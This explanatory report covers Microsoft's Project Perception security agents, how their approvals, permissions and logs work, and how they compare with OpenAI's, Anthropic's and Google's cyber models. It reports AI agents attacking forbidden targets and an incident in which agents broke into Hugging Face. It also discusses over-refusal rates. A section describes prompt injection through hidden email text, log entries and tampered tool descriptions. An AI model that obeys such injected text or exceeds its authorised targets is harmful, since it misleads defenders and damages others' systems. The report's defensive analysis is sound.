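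**Green agents** turn findings into repairs. The Posture Prioritization Agent decides which weaknesses matter most. The Risk Reduction Agent can propose new rules for a web application firewall, which filters traffic before it reaches a website, or coordinate software updates through Intune. The organisation's IT team still controls when the changes take effect.

### How the harness coordinates the agents

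The harness assigns work to agents through playbooks, which are reusable plans that bring together the right agents for a goal such as investigating an attack. An analyst can choose a playbook or describe the goal in a chat and have Perception select the agents. According to Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right*, technical staff can also run the agents' actions from a command line.

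A playbook can also have a trigger, a condition that starts it automatically. For example, each new phishing report could start the triage playbook. The agents can then begin before an analyst opens the alert, and they can work on several attacks at once.

Each run takes place in a session that an analyst can follow. According to the United Nations University (UNU), sessions record the agents' actions and recommendations, along with human approvals and other interventions. The harness also restricts each agent to the permissions it needs and requests approval before critical actions.

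Customers pay for Perception by usage, so automatic triggers can add to the bill. A wave of phishing emails, for example, might start hundreds of playbooks before anyone notices. Microsoft lets customers set a budget, track their spending against it, and see costs by agent, playbook and user.

### How decisions become actions

Foley reported in July that Microsoft had not specified how the actuators would carry out agents' decisions. According to later descriptions, actuators can, for example, isolate a device from the network, take away someone's access or block an AI agent that an attacker has compromised.

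Microsoft has an advantage here because it already sells the products that control many customers' accounts and devices. Perception can end a session through Entra or update a laptop through Intune without the customer building a new connection. The advantage is smaller when a customer manages its accounts or devices with another supplier's products.

### A phishing incident from first alert to fix

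In the launch demonstrations, blue agents gathered information about threats, red agents looked for ways to break in, and blue agents then prioritised the results and wrote detections. Green agents drafted fixes and proposed them on GitHub. Forrester notes that these demonstrations covered only web application security, so they didn't show how Perception would handle a phishing attack.

The following invented incident shows how the agents could work together, based on the tasks Microsoft has described. It includes agents still in preview, and the exact order of the hand-offs is an assumption. The points where a person decides are in bold.

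An accounts clerk at a county library receives an email that looks like an invoice, with a code and instructions to enter it on Microsoft's real sign-in page. The clerk enters the code and unknowingly approves a criminal's session, as in the EvilTokens campaigns. A colleague receives the same email and reports it.

1. The report raises an alert, which triggers the triage playbook. The Triage Agent concludes that the email is phishing. It explains that the sender is new and that the recipients hadn't asked for a code.
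2. The Attack Investigation Agent takes over. It finds that the clerk entered the code at 9:10 and that a session began a minute later from another country. The intruder then opened a document containing the address of a staff page on the library's website, and visited the page. None of this had raised an alert. The agent recommends ending the session and locking the account. It doesn't recommend isolating the clerk's laptop, because the intruder never used it.
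3. **An analyst approves the response.** Entra ends the session and locks the account.
4. The Threat Intelligence Agent finds an article about the phishing kit and passes the main details to the Detection Authoring Agent. The latter drafts a rule that flags every sign-in using a device code. On the library's past data, the rule would have raised 400 alerts in a month, because the screens in the meeting rooms sign in this way. The agent excludes those screens, which reduces the number to three.
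5. **The analyst turns on the revised rule.**
6. The Recon Agent examines the website and finds that anyone on the internet can reach the staff page. The Posture Prioritization Agent puts this weakness at the top of its list, since an intruder has already found the page.
7. The Risk Reduction Agent proposes a firewall rule that would make the page available only from the library's own network. **A network administrator checks the rule and deploys it.**
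8. MDASH scans the website's source code, finds a flaw in how the staff page checks passwords and drafts a repair. **A developer reviews the repair and merges it.**

The library has now protected its website, but another criminal could still trick an employee with a device code. An identity administrator has to decide whether to limit device-code sign-in to the meeting-room screens. The published examples of the Risk Reduction Agent's work involve firewall rules and software updates, so the administrator may have to make this change without its help.

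The first approval is the most urgent because the intruder keeps access until the analyst responds. If the agents take two minutes to recommend a response and the analyst takes another 40 to approve it, the analyst accounts for 95% of the delay. A few hours' wait on the other decisions is less likely to give this intruder more access.

### Where MDASH and its model fit in

MDASH does the work of both red and green agents, since it finds flaws and helps to repair them. It starts from the source code, while the Web App Pen Test Agent tests an application by attacking it, so the two can find different problems. For example, MDASH might find a flaw in a rarely used function, while an attack on the live site could reveal a mistake in the server's setup.

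Spcnet.it reports that MDASH accepts codebases of up to 5 gigabytes and analyzes them in smaller units. Teams can also start a scan from a command line. Perception became generally available while MDASH was still in preview, so customers evidently don't need MDASH to use the other agents.

Microsoft promised in July that Perception would use MAI-Cyber-1-Flash for more than code scanning, but there is little evidence that it now does. Microsoft's current product page lists the "MAI-Cyber-Flash lineage" among Perception's models without saying which agents use them. Spcnet.it mentions version 1.1 of the model and its successor only in connection with MDASH.

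TrustList says the successor, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, is meant to investigate threats as well as find vulnerabilities and recommend fixes, and that it is coming to several of Microsoft's security products. Microsoft may therefore keep its July promise mainly with the newer model. So far, the only confirmed use of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is code scanning in MDASH.

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash handles only text, which would also be a problem in phishing triage because phishing emails often contain images, such as a company logo or a picture of an invoice. It would need another model or tool to describe the images first. When Microsoft introduced an earlier phishing triage agent, it said the agent used "multi-modal" AI, which can process more than one kind of input.

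The benchmark and cost claims from July are about MDASH's work on source code. That work is very different from judging emails or tracing an intruder, so the claims don't apply to Perception as a whole either.

### How Perception differs from Defender and Security Copilot

Defender is a separate and much older product than Perception that detects and blocks attacks on devices, accounts, email and cloud services. It supplies many of Perception's signals and can carry out some of Perception's decisions. Analysts also use Perception through the Defender portal. Defender can block many attacks without Perception.

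Security Copilot began as a chat assistant. An analyst can ask it about an incident, and Microsoft says it examines the incident step by step using Defender data and answers follow-up questions. Microsoft calls Security Copilot "AI that assists" and Perception "AI that acts". It sells the two products separately and describes them as complementary.

The distinction is less clear because Security Copilot also has agents. Microsoft introduced its Phishing Triage Agent in 2025. By this spring, according to Microsoft, Security Copilot's triage agent could also handle some alerts about cloud services and accounts, including alerts about password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. Perception's Triage Agent does much the same job and probably developed from Security Copilot's.

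Trent (2026), in *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security*, distinguishes the products by what they do. Security Copilot analyses information from Microsoft and other sources, MDASH looks for flaws in source code, and Perception coordinates agents throughout the defence process. Trent adds that people find the products' overlap more confusing than their differences.

### What customers can use now

The November release covers investigation better than repair. All four blue agents are generally available, but the Risk Reduction Agent is still in preview. A customer who avoids preview features can use Perception to investigate an attack and draft new detections, but must handle many fixes another way. At the July launch, Axios described agents that could write and deploy software patches, so the repair features have taken longer to arrive.

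Several related features were also in preview after the November release:

- **Integrations with other companies' products:** The Triage, Attack Investigation and Detection Authoring agents can use signals from certain other suppliers. Microsoft plans to add more suppliers in the coming months. This should help the agents follow an intruder who moves between Microsoft's systems and someone else's.
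- **Vulnerability shielding:** This Defender feature temporarily protects machines that have a known flaw until the organisation installs the permanent fix. It looks for the narrowest protection that will work, to avoid disrupting more than necessary. Microsoft has turned it on by default, and during an attack it can act by itself.
- **Dynamic Agent Risk:** This feature assesses the AI agents that an organisation's employees use, including those from other companies, such as Claude Code. Spcnet.it says it considers how exposed each agent is, how it behaves and how much damage it could do if an attacker took it over.

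Vulnerability shielding could help organisations that are slow to install Microsoft's updates, but it is part of Defender, not one of Perception's red, blue or green agents.

The main change planned for December, the switch to MAI Cyber 2 Flash, affects MDASH.

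## What Perception's agents may do without approval, and how well they do it

Microsoft promised both machine speed and human control when it launched Perception, but waiting for a person's approval slows an agent down. Fernando Montenegro, an analyst at Futurum, argued that most of the product's value lies in autonomous action, for which Microsoft still requires human approval. But he thought Microsoft was right to require it, because proposing a fix is much easier than earning enough trust to let an agent carry it out.

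Microsoft argues on its current product page that autonomous defence can grow only when customers trust it enough to turn it on. It advises them to start with low-risk tasks and automate more as their confidence grows. Its advertising has also become more cautious. The preview-period page, *Project Perception*, had the line "You set the strategy; the agents carry the load." The current version is "You set the guardrails and approve high-impact actions."

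### Which decisions need a person

Perception's agents can do most of the analysis alone, while changes to the customer's systems are more likely to need approval:

| Step | Does a person have to approve it? |
|---|---|
| Start work on a new alert | No, if the customer has set up a trigger |
| Give a verdict on an alert | No |
| Trace an attack and recommend a response | No |
| Lock an account or isolate a device | Yes, if it counts as a critical action |
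| Patch a machine | Yes, according to Futurum |

Futurum reported in July that Microsoft planned to let agents take reversible steps, such as isolating a machine, later that year. In its November announcement, Microsoft still described isolating a device as something the Attack Investigation Agent recommends.

Microsoft and the customer share responsibility for the rules on approval. The harness requests approval before "critical" actions, but the product page doesn't define the word. The customer sets permissions and policies, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) advises customers to establish which actions need approval. UNU's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026) says high-impact actions "can" require approval, which suggests that whether they do depends partly on the customer's settings. The person reviewing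 a recommendation can approve it, reject it, suggest an alternative or stop the session.

These rules have a gap, because deciding that an alert is harmless doesn't look like a high-impact action. For example, Microsoft says that Security Copilot's Phishing Triage Agent, the forerunner of Perception's Triage Agent, automatically resolves reported emails that it considers harmless. If it considers an email dangerous, Defender proposes a response for an analyst to approve. So no analyst checks the decision to ignore an email, even though ignoring a real attack could do far more damage than acting on a harmless email.

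Analysts can review the reasoning behind the Triage Agent's verdicts. But the agent saves them time only if they examine some alerts less carefully than before, and they have the least reason to re-examine those it classifies as harmless.

### Permissions, logs and undoing mistakes

An agent needs an identity, much like an employee's account, so that administrators can control and trace its actions. The permissions Microsoft lists for the Phishing Triage Agent let it read security data, read emails that employees report, and classify alerts. With only these permissions, a faulty agent could dismiss a real attack but couldn't lock anyone's account.

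Administrators can limit an agent's permissions to a single resource. In its general guidance on agents, Microsoft gives the example of an agent that may read the passwords and keys in one digital vault but has no wider access. Microsoft also blocks agents from holding high-privilege roles in Entra. Forrester recommends giving each agent its own permissions, even when several work as a team, so that a mistake by one is easier to trace and contain.

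Customers can also restrict an agent after it starts behaving suspiciously. In *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, Bishop (2026) reported that new features in Perception and Microsoft 365 E7, a business subscription, assess each agent's risk and can stop it from making changes, shut it down or require a person to step in.

Microsoft says Perception logs every agent action. Futurum reports that governance runs through Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing AI agents. Agent 365 records when each session started and whether it finished or failed, and includes an AI-written summary. The agent's explanation of its reasoning is optional. If an action is missing, Microsoft tells customers to ask the agent's developer (Microsoft itself, for Perception's own agents) whether the agent logs it correctly, so a log can be incomplete.

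Some mistakes are easy to reverse. According to *Use the action center*, a Microsoft guide to Defender, analysts can undo actions such as isolating a device, quarantining a file or stopping a service. Perception acts through Defender, so analysts can probably undo many of its actions the same way. However, this doesn't repair harm already done. If an agent isolates the computer that runs a library's lending system, a librarian can reconnect it in minutes, but visitors can't borrow books until then. If an agent wrongly closes an alert, reopening it the next day won't recover anything an intruder stole overnight.

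### How agents like these can fail

**A wrong verdict can hide a real attack.** The Attack Investigation Agent may never examine an alert that the Triage Agent dismissed. Forrester warns that agents can take different steps and give different answers each time, and that failures can cascade when they work together. A chain of five agents that are each right 98% of the time is right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵) if none catches another's mistakes.

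**A repair can break something that works.** In the earlier phishing example, the Risk Reduction Agent proposed making a library's staff page available only from the library's own network. That would keep out the intruder, but also the librarian who drives the mobile library. The agent may have no record of the van, so the rule could look safe. Even carefully prepared changes can go wrong, as Microsoft's July update apparently did on some Dell computers. Microsoft can't test all of Perception's proposed fixes in advance, because they depend on each customer's systems.

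**Hostile text can misdirect an agent.** This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it analyses as one stream of text and may mistake one for the other. Security agents are especially exposed because attackers write much of what these agents read. A phishing email could contain white text on a white background saying that the message is safe and that the security team has already checked it. An attacker could also type an instruction into the username box of a sign-in page, knowing that the failed attempt would appear in a log.

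The tools an agent uses can carry such instructions too. TechRepublic reports that Microsoft has warned about this risk with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. Each tool comes with a description that the agent reads to learn what the tool does. An attacker who tampers with that description could lead an authorised agent to reveal data or take unintended actions, and the agent's requests would still look legitimate.

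Narrow permissions limit the damage from prompt injection, but they can't prevent a phishing email from causing the Triage Agent to classify it as harmless, because classifying emails is the agent's job. A separate check in ordinary software would help. For example, it could send an analyst every message from a new sender that asks for a sign-in code, regardless of the agent's verdict.

**People can approve actions without reading them.** Suppose an analyst gets 200 approval requests in an eight-hour shift, and each takes three minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all would take ten hours, so the analyst has to rush some or leave them waiting. Defender already lets analysts select several investigations and approve their actions together, which is convenient for routine actions but makes it easy to overlook a bad one. Analysts might therefore have better control if agents handled easily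 reversible actions alone, leaving them fewer requests and more time to study each one. UNU recommends testing the approval process under the pressure of a realistic incident.

Trent says that analysts working with the agents spend less time repeating the same investigation steps and more time judging the agents' reasoning and deciding what the agents may do alone. This requires as much expertise as the old work, and possibly more, because a language model's wrong explanation can sound convincing.

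### What the performance figures measure

Microsoft's 80% figure for the Triage Agent is the share of alerts on which it can give a verdict, not the share of verdicts that are correct. Tadros notes that even this coverage isn't guaranteed.

There is much less evidence on accuracy. Microsoft says in its documentation that the Phishing Triage Agent achieved "measurable improvements in triage accuracy and efficiency in controlled evaluations", but gives no numbers there. The claim also covers only phishing, although the agent now handles other kinds of alert.

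Customers' reports are positive but don't settle how well the agents perform. Karsten Bode, a security architect at the testing company TÜV SÜD, said in Microsoft's November announcement that the Triage Agent covers many incidents and gives analysts a "helpful foundation" for faster decisions. St. Luke's reported figure of 200 hours saved a month is more concrete, but an agent that closed alerts carelessly would save time too. Forrester has also heard positive feedback from users of the Phishing Triage Agent, though it cautions that Perception is much more complex.

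According to Futurum, Microsoft told analysts that one Perception workflow compresses roughly 146 hours of specialist work, or more than three and a half working weeks. To judge the claim, a buyer would need to know which specialists Microsoft used for comparison and how good the results were.

No one seems to have published an independent test of Perception's accuracy. Montenegro argues that there is no easy way to verify how well a security product defends a real organisation. He also asked Microsoft whether a system demonstrated on flaws in web applications could handle attacks that deceive people. Microsoft replied that the same agents could pursue stolen passwords. This is plausible, since their tasks include tracing suspicious sign-ins, but the reply isn't evidence from a test.

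Microsoft has been more open about a related product, the Dynamic Threat Detection Agent. Security Point Break (2026) reports that in May Microsoft published data from 120 days of the agent's work in tens of thousands of customers' networks, and calls this a first for a major vendor of security agents. The agent investigates incidents that Defender has flagged and adds alerts for malicious activity that the original alert missed. Its mistakes are relatively easy to count because each false alarm reaches an analyst. A triage agent's worst mistakes are the alerts that analysts never look at, so Microsoft would need a different study to measure them.

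### How a small error rate adds up

Suppose an organisation gets 10,000 alerts a week and the Triage Agent handles 80% of them, or 8,000. Of these, 80 are real threats. The agent correctly identifies 95% of the real threats and 98% of the harmless alerts:

| | Real threats | Harmless alerts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent raises the alert with an analyst | 76 | 158 |
| Agent closes the alert | 4 | 7,762 |
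| **Total** | **80** | **7,920** |

The agent is right about 98% of the time and leaves analysts only 234 of the 8,000 alerts to examine. It also mistakenly closes alerts for four real threats a week, or 208 a year. Some of those threats may be minor, and a later alert may reveal the same attack, but a single missed intruder can cause a serious breach.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide because real threats are so rare. An agent that closed every alert would miss all 80 threats but still be right 99% of the time, more often than the useful agent. A buyer therefore needs separate error rates for real threats and harmless alerts.

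The buyer also needs the same figures for human analysts, because the agent's four misses out of 80 threats are an improvement if the organisation's analysts would have missed eight, but a step backwards if they would have missed only one.

Missed threats are hard to measure. In the example, the agent closes 7,766 alerts, of which four are real threats. If analysts rechecked 500 of them at random, they would find no mistakes about three times in four, and might wrongly conclude that the agent was nearly perfect. A better test is to stage harmless imitations of attacks and count how many the agent closes. An agent that misses 1% of such attacks would catch 300 in a row only about one time in 20, so catching all 300 would be fairly strong evidence that the miss rate is below 1%, at least for attacks like those in the test.

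TechRepublic suggests that customers also measure how long analysts spend reviewing the agents' work and what percentage of recommendations need correcting. UNU also suggests measuring the speed of repairs, and recommends comparing the agents' findings with past incidents and earlier security test results. A buyer would also want to know how often staff had to reverse the agents' actions and how long each approval took.

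### What Perception costs

At the launch, Foley reported that Microsoft would bill for Perception in Security Compute Units (SCUs), as it did for Security Copilot, and that agents would use more SCUs on tasks that needed more computation. A long investigation should therefore cost more than a quick verdict on an email. The current product page doesn't give a price per unit, and only a customer's administrators can open the cost estimator.

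Security Copilot's prices give some idea of how SCUs work, although Microsoft prices the two products separately. A customer reserves units by the hour and can allow extra use, called overage, when those run out. Licensing School's *Overage in Security Copilot* lists prices of $4 an hour for a reserved unit and $6 for an overage unit. In an example from Microsoft, a company reserves four units and sets an overage limit of six. At those prices, it would pay $16 in an hour with no overage and $52 in an hour that reached the limit. The reserved units alone would cost about $11,500 over a 30-day month, even if nobody used them.

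Customers can pay for Perception as they go or commit to an AI Flex Plan for one or three years. A company on the plan that uses the agents less than it expected can spend the rest of its commitment on other Microsoft AI services, such as GitHub Copilot.

The product page doesn't state whether the agents stop when a customer's budget runs out. If they keep working, a flood of phishing emails could produce a very large bill. If they stop, an attacker could use up the budget with thousands of crude emails, then send the dangerous one.

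## How Microsoft's release compares with OpenAI's

OpenAI had already released two models for security work when Microsoft announced MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. OpenAI's general models could do much of what defenders wanted, but they often refused because an attacker might have sent the same request. OpenAI's main aim was to reduce these refusals rather than to make scanning cheaper, so it decided to check who was asking and relax the restrictions for people it trusted.

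### The first steps, from February to April

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could lead to a patch or an attack. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and ran separate classifiers to detect suspicious activity, but both safeguards could also hinder honest work. Under the programme, people who verified their identity would have fewer requests blocked, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation.

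On 14 April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the model could examine compiled software without the source code, which is useful for studying malware. MDASH can't do this because it needs the source code.

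Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.4-Cyber appeared to be OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos, and found the announcement hard to follow. The access rules became clearer in May.

### What the three levels of May permitted

On 7 May, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access and shows how far the model would go at each one:

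| Level | Who could use it | Intended work | How far it went in OpenAI's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General work, including programming | Offered to write a scanner for affected versions |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Reviewing code, sorting vulnerabilities, analysing malware, writing detections and checking patches | Wrote an exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on |
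| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller vetted group, initially defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised red-teaming and penetration testing | Prepared an attack on a live website |

The example concerned CVE-2025-55182, a published flaw in React Server Components, which programmers use to build websites. For the library's program, the ordinary model might explain how to limit the length of names. With verified access, it would also write the 17-character name and a test copy of the program. GPT-5.5-Cyber would be willing to try the name at the front desk of a working library.

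That last step is legitimate only if the library has agreed to it. A web address doesn't show who owns the site, so OpenAI has to rely largely on vetting, monitoring and the customer's word. OpenAI said its safeguards would still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

Individuals verified their identity with a photo of a government-issued document, which the company Persona processed, Willison reported. They could apply through ChatGPT, while businesses applied through OpenAI's sales staff, according to TestingCatalog. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to turn on phishing-resistant account protection. Organisations could instead confirm that their own sign-in systems resisted phishing.

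OpenAI said it designed the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor, still thought it looked more useful for multi-step work, according to the University of Illinois' *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026). Fewer refusals could explain much of that. A model with a 2% chance of refusing each step will refuse at least once in about a third of 20-step tasks.

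### Stronger models and more ways to use them

The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 22 June and was more capable as well as more permissive. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that it solved 39.5% of the tasks on ExploitGym, the test of writing working attacks, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. These figures can't be compared directly with the ExploitGym results given earlier. The benchmark's creators measured only 13% for GPT-5.5 with a two-hour limit per task, so the test conditions evidently make a large difference.

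In June, OpenAI added a partner programme to Daybreak, its wider security effort. Security companies in the programme can build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into their own products. Their customers benefit from the model but can't use it directly. Until then, approved organisations had mainly used OpenAI's cyber models on systems they owned or had permission to test, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*.

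OpenAI also helped found Patch the Planet, which pays researchers to check AI-generated reports and patches before passing them to open-source maintainers. More than 30 projects had agreed to take part, including the programming language Python. The checks should spare small teams the flood of reports that Microsoft warned about.

On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer filters for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers the specialised cyber models. The first new model in the Red tier was GPT-5.6-Cyber, based on the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced security requests that each model completed:

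| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes OpenAI's outer filters, but this barely changed how often GPT-5.6 Sol refused these requests. Nearly all the refusals therefore came from the model's own training, so OpenAI needed a separately trained model for this work. The test measures how often a model responds to a request, so a completed request may not have produced working code.

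One of OpenAI's examples also shows that its limits had loosened since May, when credential theft was on the list of activities it would still block. In the example, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request to write a tool that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome browser cookies. Cookies can keep a person signed in to a website, so a thief can use them much like a password. A tester with permission may have a good reason to build such a tool, but it would work equally well for a thief.

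In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed parts of the model's development to strengthen its protections. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work.

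GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised version of Astra, followed on 5 November. OpenAI trained it to attack only targets that a researcher has authorised, in response to the July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test that surrounds a difficult task with easy but forbidden targets. Without extra safety instructions, the new model attacked a forbidden target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no attacks on forbidden targets.

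### The two approaches side by side

| | Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | OpenAI's cyber models |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 137 billion parameters, 5 billion active | Not disclosed |
| Cost | The main selling point | Not a selling point; GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to use more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Training | Cautious about ambiguous requests | Permissive for authorised work |
| Form | A component of MDASH | Models that customers can direct themselves |
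| Who is admitted | Approved MDASH customers | Vetted individuals and organisations |
| Evidence of ability | Four benchmarks for the model alone; most other results are for MDASH | Public and internal benchmarks, and flaws found in real software |
| Evidence on safeguards | No success or refusal rates | Rates for some refusals, attempts to trick models and forbidden actions |

Microsoft trained a small model to do routine security work cheaply, and intends it to run constantly over large amounts of code. OpenAI instead adapted its strongest general models for experts working on a few difficult targets.

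**Training.** If MAI-Cyber-1-Flash refuses a task, MDASH can hand it to GPT-5.4, so the model's caution is less of a problem for Microsoft than it would be if people used the model directly. Researchers using GPT-5.5-Cyber had no such backup, and OpenAI says researchers complained about persistent refusals.

MDASH's agents write the instructions for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, whereas a Daybreak customer can write the instructions for OpenAI's models. The customer can therefore use the models for jobs that no product designer planned, but also has to do more to control them. OpenAI advises customers to run the models in isolated environments, specify which systems they may access and monitor what they do. A harness can automate much of this work.

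An independent researcher can apply to OpenAI for access with an identity document, while Microsoft's MDASH preview has been for organisations. But OpenAI has been more selective with its strongest models. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small group of Daybreak Red customers, whose requests had to come from approved networks by default.

OpenAI has published more than Microsoft about how its models behave, including some unflattering results. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model it came from on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. It also trailed that model on ExploitBench, a test of writing browser exploits, under the standard step limit. Many of these tests are internal, so outsiders can't repeat them.

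OpenAI also names an outside tester, the security lab Irregular, while Microsoft's model card names none. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most security tasks, but Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, Riley reported. Among the most capable models, security training may therefore affect a model's willingness to do security tasks more than its ability to do them.

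Microsoft has been more open than OpenAI about its model's size and what went into its training. It also listed 26 CVEs that MDASH helped to find, though all predate MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. In August, OpenAI reported more than 400 flaws in an unnamed "popular operating system kernel", but outsiders couldn't check these while repairs were under way. Its November results are more specific. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla has released fixes for many of the 81.

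### The case for each approach

OpenAI's best argument is that nobody can predict which defenders will need powerful tools. Defenders include hospital staff, volunteers who maintain software, independent researchers and large companies. OpenAI wrote in April that it didn't want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that the risk depends on the user as well as the model. Other developers will release capable models, some of which anyone can download, so withholding a model from honest users won't keep similar abilities from attackers for long.

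Direct access also lets experts follow unexpected leads. Jared Atkinson, technology chief at the security company SpecterOps, said in OpenAI's August announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. This is a customer's praise in a product announcement, but the benefit is plausible. A scanner with fixed stages would be less useful for that kind of research.

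Microsoft's best argument is that most organisations don't have such experts. They need a tool that checks their code, discards bad reports and sends the rest to the right developer. Putting the model inside a product also makes safety depend less on judging each request correctly. A stolen MDASH account gives the thief a powerful scanner, but a stolen Daybreak Red account is more dangerous because its model responds to 95% of advanced requests, including requests for attack tools. To reduce this danger, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to sign in with a hardware security key since 1 September.

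The product approach is better for routine scanning and direct access is better for research, and the companies have moved towards offering both. OpenAI's partner programme resembles MDASH in that the customer sees the results while the supplier keeps control of the model. OpenAI also has its own code scanner, Codex Security, which looks for flaws, tests them and proposes patches. By June, it had scanned more than 30,000 codebases.

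### Supplier, partner and competitor

Microsoft relies on OpenAI for the hardest work in MDASH. It also has access to OpenAI's more permissive models, and in June it tried GPT-5.5-Cyber on the CyberGym tasks it had failed. In its May policy post, Microsoft said the two companies "work closely" through Trusted Access for Cyber.

The July release used GPT-5.4, although OpenAI had newer general models and a specialised one. Price may be part of the reason, and Microsoft already had experience of running MDASH with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's rules may also have mattered. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit access to its permissive models on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about who is using them and why. Its partner programme let companies build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into their products, but not GPT-5.5-Cyber. Microsoft may therefore have been allowed to test the stronger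 model but not to sell it inside MDASH.

OpenAI is helping Microsoft's competitors. Its first partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, whose products compete with Defender, and Microsoft wasn't on the published list. Two days after announcing GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI made it available to eligible customers on Amazon's cloud, the main rival to Azure, according to AWS's *Daybreak Red*. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to increase sales to businesses, and that its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, came from the security software industry.

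Microsoft is also reducing its dependence on OpenAI. The Decoder describes Microsoft's new role as an orchestrator of AI models, after years in which exclusive distribution of OpenAI's models fuelled Azure's growth. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is part of that shift. But a supplier that handles only the hardest tenth of the work can still have a lot of influence if nobody else can do that part as well.

Microsoft does have alternatives. It takes part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected defenders early access to its Mythos models. Microsoft's engineers have also already tried an older Anthropic model in MDASH's prove stage.

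### How Anthropic and Google compare

Anthropic began with the tightest limits of the four companies. In May, it allowed about 40 organisations to use Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*. Some of them belonged to Glasswing, whose members share how they are testing the model. In October, Anthropic reorganised its access programme into three tiers, making it more like OpenAI's.

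Google has tried both approaches. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber is the closest counterpart to Microsoft's model. Shao describes Google's earlier emphasis on a light, inexpensive model for scanning large codebases repeatedly. Google also has CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, so it too combines models with software that checks their work. More recently, Google has offered vetted defenders its much larger Gemini 4 Argon without the usual security restrictions, through its Fairwind Program.

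Microsoft therefore differs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mainly in having to get its strongest security models from outside the company. The other three can each offer trusted experts one of the most capable models in the world.

### What the December tests mean for a small model

The most capable models have improved quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests them on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. This spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 managed 2 of 10 soon afterwards, and GPT-5.6 Sol later managed 7, according to OpenAI.

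On 1 December, the AI Security Institute published results from a harder range called Zero Energy. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose design had passed a security review and that had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical problem stopped its last attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported.

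Twelve successes out of 12 don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do this well about one time in 20. But luck can't plausibly explain the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July.

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had turned off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real security team might have noticed the intrusion within five hours, and the public version of the model should refuse to attempt it. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security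 Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

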